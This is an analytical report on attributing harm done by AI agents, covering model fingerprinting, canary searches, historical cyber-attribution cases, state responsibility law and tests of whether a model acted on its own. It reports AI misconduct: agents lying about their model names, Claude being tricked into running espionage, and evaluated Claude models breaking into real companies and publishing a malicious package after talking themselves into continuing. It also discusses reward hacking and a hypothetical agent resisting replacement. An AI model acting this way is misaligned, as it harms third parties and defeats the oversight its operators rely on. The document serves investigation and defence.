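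These figures are among the best so far, but they come from a favourable setting. Yan and colleagues consider an agent that is doing an ordinary errand, such as looking up the weather, and answers the questions according to its model's preferences. An attacker who knew about the method could have a simple script answer the questions at random instead.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services for attacking agents. The decoys hold fake credentials and release them only after the visitor supplies something informative. One decoy prompts the visitor for the name of its model and then for several short texts, such as a risk assessment, which the agent writes to get the credentials.

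Agents often gave false names first, usually those of retired models. In one run, an agent using Grok 4.6 sent 123 connection requests under 41 names, some in several spellings, and gave its true name once. Pasquini and colleagues therefore take the first name that is neither a placeholder nor a common false name. This name was correct in 89 percent of runs. If no name qualifies, a classifier compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. On two decoys, the combined method identified the correct model from 15 candidates in 90 to 92 percent of runs.

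Most of that accuracy came from agents naming themselves. Using writing style alone, the classifier identified the model in 36 to 54 percent of runs, depending on the decoy and on whether it had seen the task and the agent's harness before. Random guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time.

The researchers then instructed agents using six of the models to give a false name. The declared name was correct in 8 percent of runs, down from 95 percent, while the style classifier's accuracy fell only from 81 to 77 percent. The classifier scored higher in this test because its training data included every model, task and harness involved. The combined method also failed, because it accepts any plausible name before it checks style. An investigator who expects deception should check style first.

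An agent's behaviour can also help identify its harness. Some harnesses shorten passwords before the model receives them, so an attempt to log in with a shortened password is a clue to which harness the agent uses. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow server. Pasquini and colleagues used such signs to identify the correct harness out of four in 92 percent of runs. They also cite an earlier method, Trace, which recognised the model family from an agent's commands in 98 percent of sessions, but only in a single scenario with seven families, each represented by one model.

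Real investigations are harder than these tests because the culprit may be using a model that nobody has sampled. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists other things that make a model harder to recognize, including randomness in its output, different standing instructions, filters, the surrounding text and updates to the model. According to *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a provider can also tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint.

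Identifying the model doesn't always identify the provider, because many companies host the same open-weight models and resellers may supply something other than what they advertise. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, found a commercial service sold under a proprietary flagship brand whose answers he could not distinguish statistically from those of an open-weight Qwen model. Recognizing the model is most useful for deciding where to send a canary request first. It can't identify one account among the millions that use the same model.

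### Where the trail ends

None of the routes through a provider work if the operator runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Chocron and colleagues leave this case out of their protocol, arguing that even sophisticated attackers, including a suspected state group, have relied on hosted models because those are more capable. Some operators pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them, and investigators can search that company's logs just as they can any other provider's.

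Recent evidence makes the argument less reassuring. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use agents, and its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* explains how to defend against them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining hacking frameworks originally built for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. If old weaknesses are enough, an attacker doesn't need the best hosted model and has less reason to accept being logged by a provider.

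If the attacker bought access from a reseller, the provider still has a complete record, but it is under the account of the reseller or of someone whose access key the reseller stole. A canary search would find that account, but hundreds of customers may be using it, and only the reseller could identify which of them ran the session. A reseller who is already breaking the law has little reason to keep those records or hand them over. The provider can close the account, which stops the session but probably delays the attacker by only a few hours.

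Some attackers also split an operation between models. Lawfare describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. Each provider then has only part of the conversation, which may look harmless, and a canary that reaches one model may never reach the other. To combine the parts, investigators need both providers' records and a detail that appears in both, such as a victim's name or a sequence of times.

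In that case, researchers at OALABS obtained the hacker's working directory from a compromised machine he had been using for his attacks. Pasquini and colleagues mention a similar case, in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified DeepSeek and the harness Hermes Agent from files the attacker had accidentally exposed. Both discoveries depended on access to the attacker's files, and a more careful attacker might not have left any.

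Knowing which tools were used doesn't establish who used them. Martin reports that Artex was the framework the NCSC encountered most often, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

### The privacy objection

Each of these methods could expose people who have done nothing wrong. If every agent carried a permanent identifier, websites could track one person's agent from a pharmacy's site to a political party's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Yan and colleagues present their model-recognition method as a threat, because the operator of a malicious website can use it to identify a visiting model and choose a prompt injection that works on that model.

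Another objection to canary searches is that the provider has to examine the conversations of everyone who was active at the time. The search resembles a geofence request, in which police ask a technology company to identify every phone that was near a crime scene. A government could also plant a canary on a banned news site and ask the provider which users had sent an agent to read the site.

Supporters of identifiers reply that identifiers do not have to be public or universal. *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes showing them only to certain parties, and Chan thinks they are most justified where an agent can have a large effect, for instance by moving money or contacting real people. An identifier could also be a number that only the provider can link to a customer.

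Chocron and colleagues point out that a canary search runs entirely within the provider's systems, covers a short window and doesn't reveal unrelated conversations to the police. Ordinary customers don't have to register anything in advance. Providers already run automated safety checks on what their customers write, so the search adds less scrutiny than it may seem to.

These replies are fairly convincing for exact text, because a random string will almost never match an innocent customer's text. They are less convincing for canaries matched by meaning, because a low threshold can produce hundreds of false matches. They also don't address the worry about the banned news site, where a perfectly accurate search would do the most damage. A sensible rule would let the provider review matches and stop an ongoing attack itself, but require a court order before it names anyone. Courts would have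 to examine the purpose of the search as well as its accuracy, and a provider would need to be free to refuse requests from governments whose courts don't examine both.

### From an account to a person

A canary match proves that a session received the content containing the canary, but not that the session did the harm. A search engine's agent might have visited the same page, or the victim's own email assistant might have summarised the planted message. A culprit who suspects a canary could also copy the text into a message to someone else's agent, so that a second account matches and draws suspicion. The provider therefore has to compare the session's tool calls with the victim's logs. If the session issued the same 40 commands that appear in the logs, in the same order and at the same times, it almost certainly did the harm.

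The account holder may be innocent even if investigators have found the right session. Someone may have stolen the access key, or a whole department may share it. An outsider may have used prompt injection to turn a harmless agent against a third party. Chocron and colleagues note that the session then belongs to the operator's account, although the outsider caused the harm. The agent may also have exceeded its instructions. Login records, payment details and the instructions in the transcript help distinguish these possibilities, and the account holder deserves a chance to explain before anyone publishes a name.

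In the invented power outage, a canary search might add very little. The power company's own agent sent the commands to open the breakers, so the search would lead back to the company's account. Investigators would still not know who was using the contractor's password, and they can't determine that from the provider's logs. If the intruder had planned the break-in with his own agent, a distinctive line of text from the company agent's console might appear in another account's logs. Investigators could then examine that account, but they would still need to find out who was behind it and whether that person was working for someone else.

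## Establishing whether a state is behind it, with lessons from cyber attribution

Suppose the police trace the midnight login before the invented power outage to a man in another country. He could be a thief, a bored student or an intelligence officer. Investigators have to find out who he works for, and computers seldom record that. People who investigate hacking have faced this problem since the 1990s, and some of their mistakes are well documented.

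### From machine to operator to sponsor

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes how analysts trace an attack from a compromised machine to the person carrying out the attack, and then to a sponsor. It draws on interviews with analysts in governments and security companies, and divides the work into three levels.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence | What to ask about the outage |
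|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | How did the attack work? | Logs, malicious code, network addresses | How did the intruder get the contractor's password, and which servers did he use? |
| Operational | What kind of operation was it, and who could have mounted it? | Earlier attacks, the knowledge required, political events | Has he attacked other power companies? Did he need help from an insider? |
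| Strategic | Who is responsible, and why? | All of the above, plus intelligence from outside the case | Did a government want an outage, or only the network's plans? |

Analysts become less certain as they move up the levels. A log can show that someone used a password, but it rarely shows why. Rid and Buchanan point out that a minor power outage could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something larger, or an accident during reconnaissance.

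Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, rather than as a problem that is either solved or unsolvable. The quality of the answer depends on the investigators' skill, the time they have and the attacker's care. It also depends on politics, because governments spend more on investigating attacks that did more damage. When Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it", they mean that governments decide how hard to look and when the evidence is good enough to act on, not that governments are free to choose the culprit.

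The range of available sources, which intelligence officers call the aperture, matters most at the strategic level. In 1998, American investigators discovered that intruders had been taking data from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, a case known as Moonlight Maze. They started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and even old aerial images of suspected buildings, to see whether anyone had installed new communications equipment. This evidence, which few companies could have gathered, let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

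Investigators can link a machine to an organisation by identifying a person connected to both. In 2014, Nathaniel Hartley of CrowdStrike investigated an intruder who used the name "cpyy". Registration data connected the name to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder labelled "office". The pictures showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, which Hartley identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this evidence convincing, though they report that analysts at two other companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas. Anyone can register a website in another person's name, so the link between the registration data and the person needs independent support.

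Analysts' expectations can also bias their conclusions. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might assume that Iran ordered the attack, even if nothing connected the activists to the Iranian government.

### Three wrong suspects

#### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 of the Pentagon's unclassified computer systems. The United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf at the time because Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors. Investigators found that some of the traffic had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. Officials suspected Iraq because of the combination of the route, the timing and the military targets (National Security Archive,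 2023).

The intruders were two teenagers from Cloverdale, California, and an Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who guided them. Investigators identified them after about three weeks, with help from people who ran computers the intruders had passed through. Harvard University handed over its records, and the owner of another machine stopped it from deleting old log entries. Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998) cites a report that a small Californian internet provider first alerted the FBI, after the intruders had used its system to attack others.

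Some officials had doubted the Iraqi theory much earlier. The deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, recalled in DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* that after about a week they were convinced it was probably hackers, but the overseas connection kept them from being sure. Nobody had tried to frame Iraq. The connection showed only where the traffic had passed, and the timing was weak evidence because people try to break into the Pentagon's computers all the time, so some attempt will coincide with almost any crisis.

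#### TV5Monde, 2015

In April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air for about 18 hours, according to DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015). They also posted jihadist propaganda on its website and social media accounts, and a group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate appeared to be responsible.

Two months later, French investigators were looking at Russia instead. A website with the Cyber Caliphate's branding had published information about the attack. The Moscow Times (2015) reports that this site shared a block of internet addresses and a name server with APT28, a hacking group that FireEye suspected of working with the Russian government. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde* cites a French report that someone had typed the attack's code in Cyrillic during Moscow and St Petersburg business hours.

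The shared hosting linked APT28 to the claim of responsibility, but not directly to the break-in. It was still good evidence against the jihadist story, because real jihadists had little reason to share a server with a Russian espionage group. The Cyrillic and the working hours were easier to fake than the shared hosting. Investigators still gave them more weight than the propaganda, presumably because the attackers had meant everyone to see the propaganda.

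The public attribution took much longer. France's cybersecurity agency described its investigation at a conference in 2017, but *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (Suiche, 2017) still called APT28's role alleged. France officially blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in April 2025, ten years after the attack. By then, the TV5Monde sabotage was one of several attacks it attributed to Russia. *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services, private companies, and media* (Global Voices, 2025) also covers APT28's more recent attempts to steal email passwords.

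#### Olympic Destroyer, 2018

On February 9, 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted thousands of computers during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some analysts saw similarities to Chinese groups and others to Lazarus, a North Korean one. The security company Kaspersky showed that the similarity to Lazarus was partly forged.

The forgery was in the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program to show what built it. The part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files had a header identical to one in a Lazarus program. The header indicated that this part was built with Visual Studio 6, which dates from 1998. But this part referred to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998, and it contained start-up code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. Someone had therefore copied the header from the Lazarus program.

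Kaspersky also found a second copy of the eraser with a genuine header. Its timestamp was less than two hours after the attackers had hit hotels near the Games, and Kaspersky's analysts thought the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header. The analysts had noticed the match with Lazarus on February 13, four days after the attack, but considered it too good to be true. They published their proof of the forgery in March.

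Disproving the North Korean link did not identify the culprit. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attribution an open question, although the attackers had used a private network service and a hosting company that Sofacy, another name for APT28, had used before. In October 2020, two years and eight months after the opening ceremony, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced charges against officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, which analysts track separately from APT28. The suppliers had thus pointed to the right agency but the wrong group within it. The Moscow Times' *US charges Russians with cyberattacks on Ukraine, French elections, Olympics* reports that an American official accused the officers of trying to pin the attack on North Korea.

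### The usual clues when an AI agent does the work

Analysts in these cases relied on the habits of human hackers, who reuse what works, go home in the evening and write in their own language. An AI agent doesn't share all of these habits, so analysts need to check whether each kind of clue is still reliable when the attacker is an agent.

**Code reuse.** Researchers were reasonably sure that the people who wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had also written a spying program called Duqu, because the two shared rare code. An agent can write new code for each target, and two unrelated operators who use the same model may get similar code. Common tools, such as the Artex framework, are even weaker evidence because both criminals and state-sponsored groups use them. Agents also make forgery easier. An agent with a sample of Lazarus code could rebuild a program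 with the matching tools and avoid the mismatch that Kaspersky noticed. Code is still useful evidence if investigators recover the private software that directs the agents, because an operator has more reason to reuse it.

**Infrastructure.** Agents need servers and accounts, so this clue loses less of its usefulness than most. Rid and Buchanan note that a rented server may come with registration records and that attackers reuse servers to save effort. But an agent can easily set up a new server for every target. It may also use other people's accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, in which case the evidence first points to innocent people.

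**Working hours.** When the United States charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors showed that the officers' command servers had been switched off at lunchtime, at night and on weekends, Shanghai time. AI agents can work through the night, but people still instruct them and approve steps on a human schedule. The victim can rarely pick out these interventions from thousands of automated actions, though the model provider may be able to. Anyone can also fake this pattern by telling an agent to be active only during office hours in Moscow, whereas a team elsewhere might have to work nights for months to do it by hand.

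**Language.** In 2014, Kaspersky suspected that Spanish speakers wrote the Careto malware because it contained Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to know. Models write fluently in many languages, so the language of an agent's phishing emails no longer reveals much about its operator. The operator's own prompts can reveal a great deal, and a provider may have weeks of them, but a careful operator could hide their native language by writing in English or using a translator.

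**Target choice** is probably the most durable clue, since someone usually tells the agent whom to attack. One espionage program exposed in 2014 searched its victims' computers for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", material few ordinary criminals would want. But the agent may also add targets, as in the Hugging Face case, where nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target. Investigators therefore have to separate the targets the operator chose from those the agent added. Many governments also want the same secrets, so a list of embassies suggests espionage but doesn't show which government is responsible.

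**Skill and cost.** Stuxnet used four or five previously unknown vulnerabilities, and its makers needed real centrifuges to test it on, which left very few possible culprits. AI agents have weakened this kind of reasoning more than any other. Chocron and colleagues mention a lone operator who broke into several Mexican government bodies using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in a case made public in 2026. By older standards, the attack on Hugging Face would have looked like a large, well-funded operation. Mistakes are also harder to interpret. Rid and Buchanan suggest that experienced, bureaucratic organisations generally make fewer mistakes than lone activists, but a disciplined intelligence service may now use an agent that makes up passwords. An attack that needs scarce equipment or secret plans still reduces the number of suspects, because a model can't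 supply them.

Many of the clues that survive are therefore in the provider's records, if the operator uses a hosted model.

### Anthropic's case of November 2025

Anthropic had records of this kind when, in mid-September 2025, it detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

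Human operators chose the targets and built software that split each attack into small tasks. They told Claude they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then scanned the targets, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It stopped for a person's approval before breaking in, using stolen passwords to move further, and carrying out the final data theft. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

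#### How much the AI did

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was about 4 percent, less than the 10 to 20 percent Anthropic gives for human effort overall. Neither figure includes the work of building the software. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that work the hardest part. He estimated that the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI.

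The estimate is little help in determining who was responsible. Even if Claude did 90 percent of the work, people selected the victims and approved the important steps. The incident was therefore misuse and, if Anthropic is right about the sponsor, a state operation.

#### The grounds for blaming China

The report did not explain why Anthropic blamed China, and in its public summary Anthropic said only that it had high confidence. Klein separately told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and was inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not share.

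In December, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, gave similar reasons to two U.S. House subcommittees. He cited the operators' lunch breaks and technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its access to Claude.

The attackers' working hours were still visible despite their use of an agent because people remained involved. Anthropic counted perhaps four to six important human decisions per campaign. Across thirty targets, that would be up to 180 decisions, though fewer in practice because most attempts failed. This is enough to show a daily routine, but China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia. The lack of activity on the holiday helps narrow this down, although a single quiet day could be a coincidence. Someone trying to frame China could have imitated the schedule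 and the targets. A long-standing overlap in infrastructure would be much harder to imitate, and it is the evidence outsiders most need to see.

#### Criticism

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file signatures that let other organisations look for the same intruder. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared these privately with companies and research groups. Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in. Anthropic corrected its summary a day after publication because it had claimed thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

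Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, doubted that a Chinese spy agency would choose a closely watched American model over one of its own. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. That theory doesn't fit well with how the operators spread the work over many accounts and hid their connections. A more ordinary explanation for their choice is that Claude was better at the job than the alternatives. *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* (Jones, 2025) pointed to Anthropic's interest in showing how powerful its model was. That interest is a reason to be careful with the company's claims about autonomy, but it has less bearing on the claim about China, since an attack by an equally capable criminal gang would have advertised the model just as well.

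Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, and the company was better placed than anyone else to reach it. But the public cannot check the most important evidence. Nothing in the published material lets an outsider tell a team at the ministry from a private contractor or a skilled imitator.

Providers now make such judgements routinely. Malpedia, a German catalogue of malware research, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Countering misuse of AI*. A label like GTG-1002 means that Anthropic believes certain activity belongs together. The label alone doesn't mean that Anthropic knows who is behind the activity, or that a government is involved.

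### Why governments withhold proof

Governments have long asked the public to trust attributions without seeing all the evidence. In November 2014, hackers erased computers at Sony Pictures and published its internal emails. The studio was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. On December 19, less than four weeks after the attack, the FBI blamed the North Korean government. It cited similarities to earlier North Korean malware and an overlap in network addresses, but said it could not publish all its evidence because it had to protect its sources and methods.

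Many security experts, including Bruce Schneier, were unconvinced, and the security company Norse suspected a former Sony employee. In January 2015, the FBI's director, James Comey, added that the hackers had sometimes failed to hide their connections, exposing IP addresses that only North Koreans used. Later that month, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, which would explain the government's confidence. In September 2018, the Justice Department published a complaint of more than 170 pages against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. It traced his connections to the attack through a series of email and social media accounts.

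The FBI was very probably right, but the sceptics had good reason to doubt it in December 2014. The evidence it had published by then was shared code and shared infrastructure, which can mislead analysts, as Olympic Destroyer showed three years later. The strongest evidence apparently came from the NSA's access to North Korean networks, which the government could not reveal without risking that North Korea would search those networks and shut the Americans out.

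Publishing evidence also teaches forgers what analysts look for. Whoever forged the header in Olympic Destroyer knew that researchers compared such records and expected them to find this one. Attackers react quickly to publicity, too. Kaspersky's analysts told Rid and Buchanan that Careto's operators dismantled the operation within an hour of the company's report.

Rid and Buchanan nevertheless argue that governments publish too little. Details make an accusation more believable, let other researchers correct and extend it, and help other organisations defend themselves. They contrast a 2012 speech by the American defense secretary, Leon Panetta, with the 2014 charges against the Chinese officers. Panetta only hinted that Iran had attacked Saudi Aramco, while the charges named six victims and described what the officers had stolen. Even those charges contained fewer forensic details than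 a security company's report on the same unit.

Governments sometimes offer allies' agreement in place of proof. In February 2018, Britain, the United States, Denmark, Australia, Canada and New Zealand blamed Russia, within a week of one another, for NotPetya, malware that had spread around the world the previous June. Agreement among six governments is more persuasive than one government's accusation only if they examined the evidence separately, and some of them may have relied on what one ally told them.

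No treaty requires a government to publish its evidence before it accuses another. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that such accusations should be substantiated, but it set no standard of proof. An AI provider could often substantiate an accusation well enough by letting a few independent analysts examine the records in confidence. METR's work at OpenAI shows that this is practical. A provider has fewer secrets to protect than the NSA, although publishing a full account of how it detects misuse would help the next intruder avoid detection.

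### When the law treats an act as a state's own

Analysts use the term "state-sponsored" for relationships that international law treats very differently. The main legal rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. International courts regularly apply the Articles, although they aren't a treaty.

Under Article 4, anything that an organ of the state does in its official role is an act of the state. This covers ministries, armies and intelligence services, so if GRU officers carried out the Olympic attack while on duty, it was an act of the Russian state. Under Article 8, what people outside the government do counts as an act of the state if they were in fact acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control, when they did it.

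Funding and encouraging a group is not enough to meet the control test in Article 8. The United States financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. In 1986, the International Court of Justice declined to treat the contras' abuses as American acts because the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. An international criminal tribunal used a looser test in 1999, but the Court reaffirmed its own in 2007.

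In March 2025, the Justice Department charged two police officers and eight employees of the Chinese company i-Soon. It alleged that i-Soon sometimes hacked at the request of Chinese security agencies, and at other times hacked on its own initiative and then tried to sell them the stolen data. The same people could thus carry out a state operation one week and a private crime the next, and their servers, working hours and choice of targets might look identical in both. Investigators would need the orders to tell the two apart, which is one reason why Anthropic's published grounds can't settle whether GTG-1002's attacks were legally attributable to China.

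#### An agent that exceeds its orders

In the earlier example, intelligence officers send an AI agent to copy a power company's plans, and it cuts the power instead. The Articles were written for people and institutions, and an AI agent is neither. The most natural reading treats the agent as a tool of the officers who run it, so its actions are theirs even when they didn't intend them, just as a missile strike is still the navy's act if the missile veers off course and hits a ferry.

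Article 7 supports this reading. It makes a state responsible for its organs when they act in their official role, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It would be strange if a government could escape responsibility for software that acted against its instructions, but not for an officer who did the same. The government might instead plead *force majeure*, an irresistible or unforeseen event beyond its control. But Article 23 rules this out if the state helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that releases an agent into a foreign power network would find it hard to deny accepting some risk.

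Attributing the outage to a state doesn't by itself make it unlawful. The state must also have broken an obligation, and some obligations depend on what it intended. International law has no general ban on espionage, while most governments would regard a deliberate blackout as a serious violation. It is less clear whether an accidental blackout would be a violation. The agent's transcript could therefore affect how serious the act is judged to be, even if it doesn't affect whose act it was.

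The result could be different if the government had hired a private company to steal the plans. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state remains responsible when people under its effective control ignore particular instructions, but not for conduct that was only incidental to the operation. If the company's agent restarted a control server to open a locked file, causing the outage, the restart was arguably part of the theft. If the agent abandoned the task and overloaded the power company's computers by mining cryptocurrency on them, the government would have a much better defence. This distinction is harder to make when an agent chooses its own methods, and governments that want deniability have a reason to leave such work to contractors.

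The accused government or its contractor would usually hold the agent's instructions and transcript. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice allowed a victim state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when the other state had exclusive control of the territory where the proof would be. A victim could argue that exclusive control of an agent's records should have the same effect, but no court has yet ruled on this. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court did not order Serbia to hand over unredacted military records that Bosnia had requested.

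## Establishing whether the model acted on its own, and why

Anyone whose agent does harm, whether a government, a company or a criminal, can claim that the agent acted without orders. Investigators check this by comparing the harmful step with the agent's instructions. If nobody asked for the step, they must find out why the model took it, because the reason determines what needs fixing and whether the same thing is likely to happen elsewhere.

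### How much of an action was the agent's own

Gruber and Hilgert's scale of autonomy runs from actions that a user directly instructed to actions that the agent initiated. To place an action on it, investigators work backward through the transcript and check whether the reasoning before the action refers to a user's message, a note in the agent's memory, a scheduled job, or only the model's own earlier reasoning. An action that the user scheduled a month earlier counts as instructed, even if it ran at three in the morning with no message before it. If the agent scheduled the action, investigators have to look further back for what led it to do so.

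Most disputes will probably be about ambiguous instructions, because the operator and the provider can each interpret them in their own favour. A fair test is whether a competent contractor with the same instructions would have thought the model's action was allowed.

Agents that take orders from other agents are also hard to classify. Wijk and colleagues had the transcripts of 100 agents analysed to find out why they joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when the most agents joined. For 25 of them, the reasons included an assignment from another agent or an agreed division of labour. These agents had instructions, but the instructions trace back to an agent rather than a person, so the attack as a whole counts as initiated by agents.

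### Four possible reasons

Suppose the power company's agent in the invented outage opened the eleven breakers and nobody had asked it to. It could have had any of these reasons:

- A mistaken belief. The agent took the live network for the simulator that engineers use for practice.
- An over-pursued task. The agent registered that the breakers were live and that it needed an engineer's approval, but went ahead because this was the quickest way to reduce the load.
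- A trained habit of gaming tests. In training, the model had earned high scores by making a reading fall, no matter how, and it still treated the reading as the thing to satisfy. Researchers call this reward hacking.
- A goal of the model's own. The agent was after something that was no part of its task, such as keeping engineers from replacing it the next morning.

The transcript might look much the same in all four cases, so investigators need to know what would distinguish them.

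| Reason | What happens if investigators rerun the agent | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | The action stops once the agent has the correct facts | Earlier attempts to check the facts |
| Over-pursued task | Correct facts change little, but a solvable task or permission to give up stops the action | An impossible task, or many failed attempts before the harm |
| Habit of gaming tests | The action depends on what the agent has read about scoring | Similar shortcuts in unrelated tasks and in training records |
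| Goal of its own | The action continues after the task is finished or withdrawn | Steps that don't help with the task, especially if the agent hides them from people |

Impossible tasks deserve particular attention. Wijk and colleagues report that about 30 to 40 percent of the programs in ExploitGym can't be broken into in the required way, which its makers didn't intend. Testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a model that persists for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

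A single incident can have several of these reasons. In particular, a model that is strongly inclined to finish a task may accept a belief because it allows the model to continue. Anthropic's investigation of its own models is the most detailed attempt so far to distinguish such beliefs from simple mistakes.

### Three Claude models on the open internet

After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into real systems. The six runs made up three incidents, because four of them hit the same company.

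An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. In each one, the model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves the break-in worked. The prompt said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but it actually had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the flag.

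Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, couldn't find its flag and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It broke in, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it wrote at some point in its reasoning that the company was real, but it didn't stop.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for a phone number, and then for money to pay for one, before it found a free email service. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company whose scanner leaked credentials that the model used to get into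 the company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real.

The third model was an internal research model. Partway through the exercise, the test environment automatically shut down its target machine. The model then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, and it stopped.

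By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic hadn't gone looking, there might never have been an investigation.

#### An operational failure or a failure of the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It argued that the models had been given false information and had mistaken real systems for simulated ones, which was arguably reasonable. It also noted that the newest model had stopped once it recognised that a target was real, and Anthropic cautiously took this as a hopeful sign.

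This judgement doesn't fit Anthropic's account of Opus 4.7. The open connection explains how the model reached a real company, but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real. In two of the four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. That is a belief about permission, and the prompt contained no statement that real companies had agreed to take part.

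In September, Anthropic largely withdrew its first assessment. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning, the latter meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. The model tried to end the task seven more times, and meanwhile broke into a stranger's machine.

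Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened on a properly isolated network, and that is surely right. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* goes further and treats the incidents as a problem with the supply of tests, since the same partner built all four tests. But the shared partner only explains where the models had a chance to do harm. We can learn little from properly isolated tests about what the same models would have done with an open connection. The incidents required both the network's failure and the models' failure, and fixing the network would not change the models.

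Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The investigation initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which METR did not have at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff may also share confidential information with the investigators.

### Running the agent again with one thing changed

The best way to test a supposed reason is to remove it and see whether the behaviour stops. A 2025 dispute about models that resisted shutdown shows how much this test can change the interpretation of a result.

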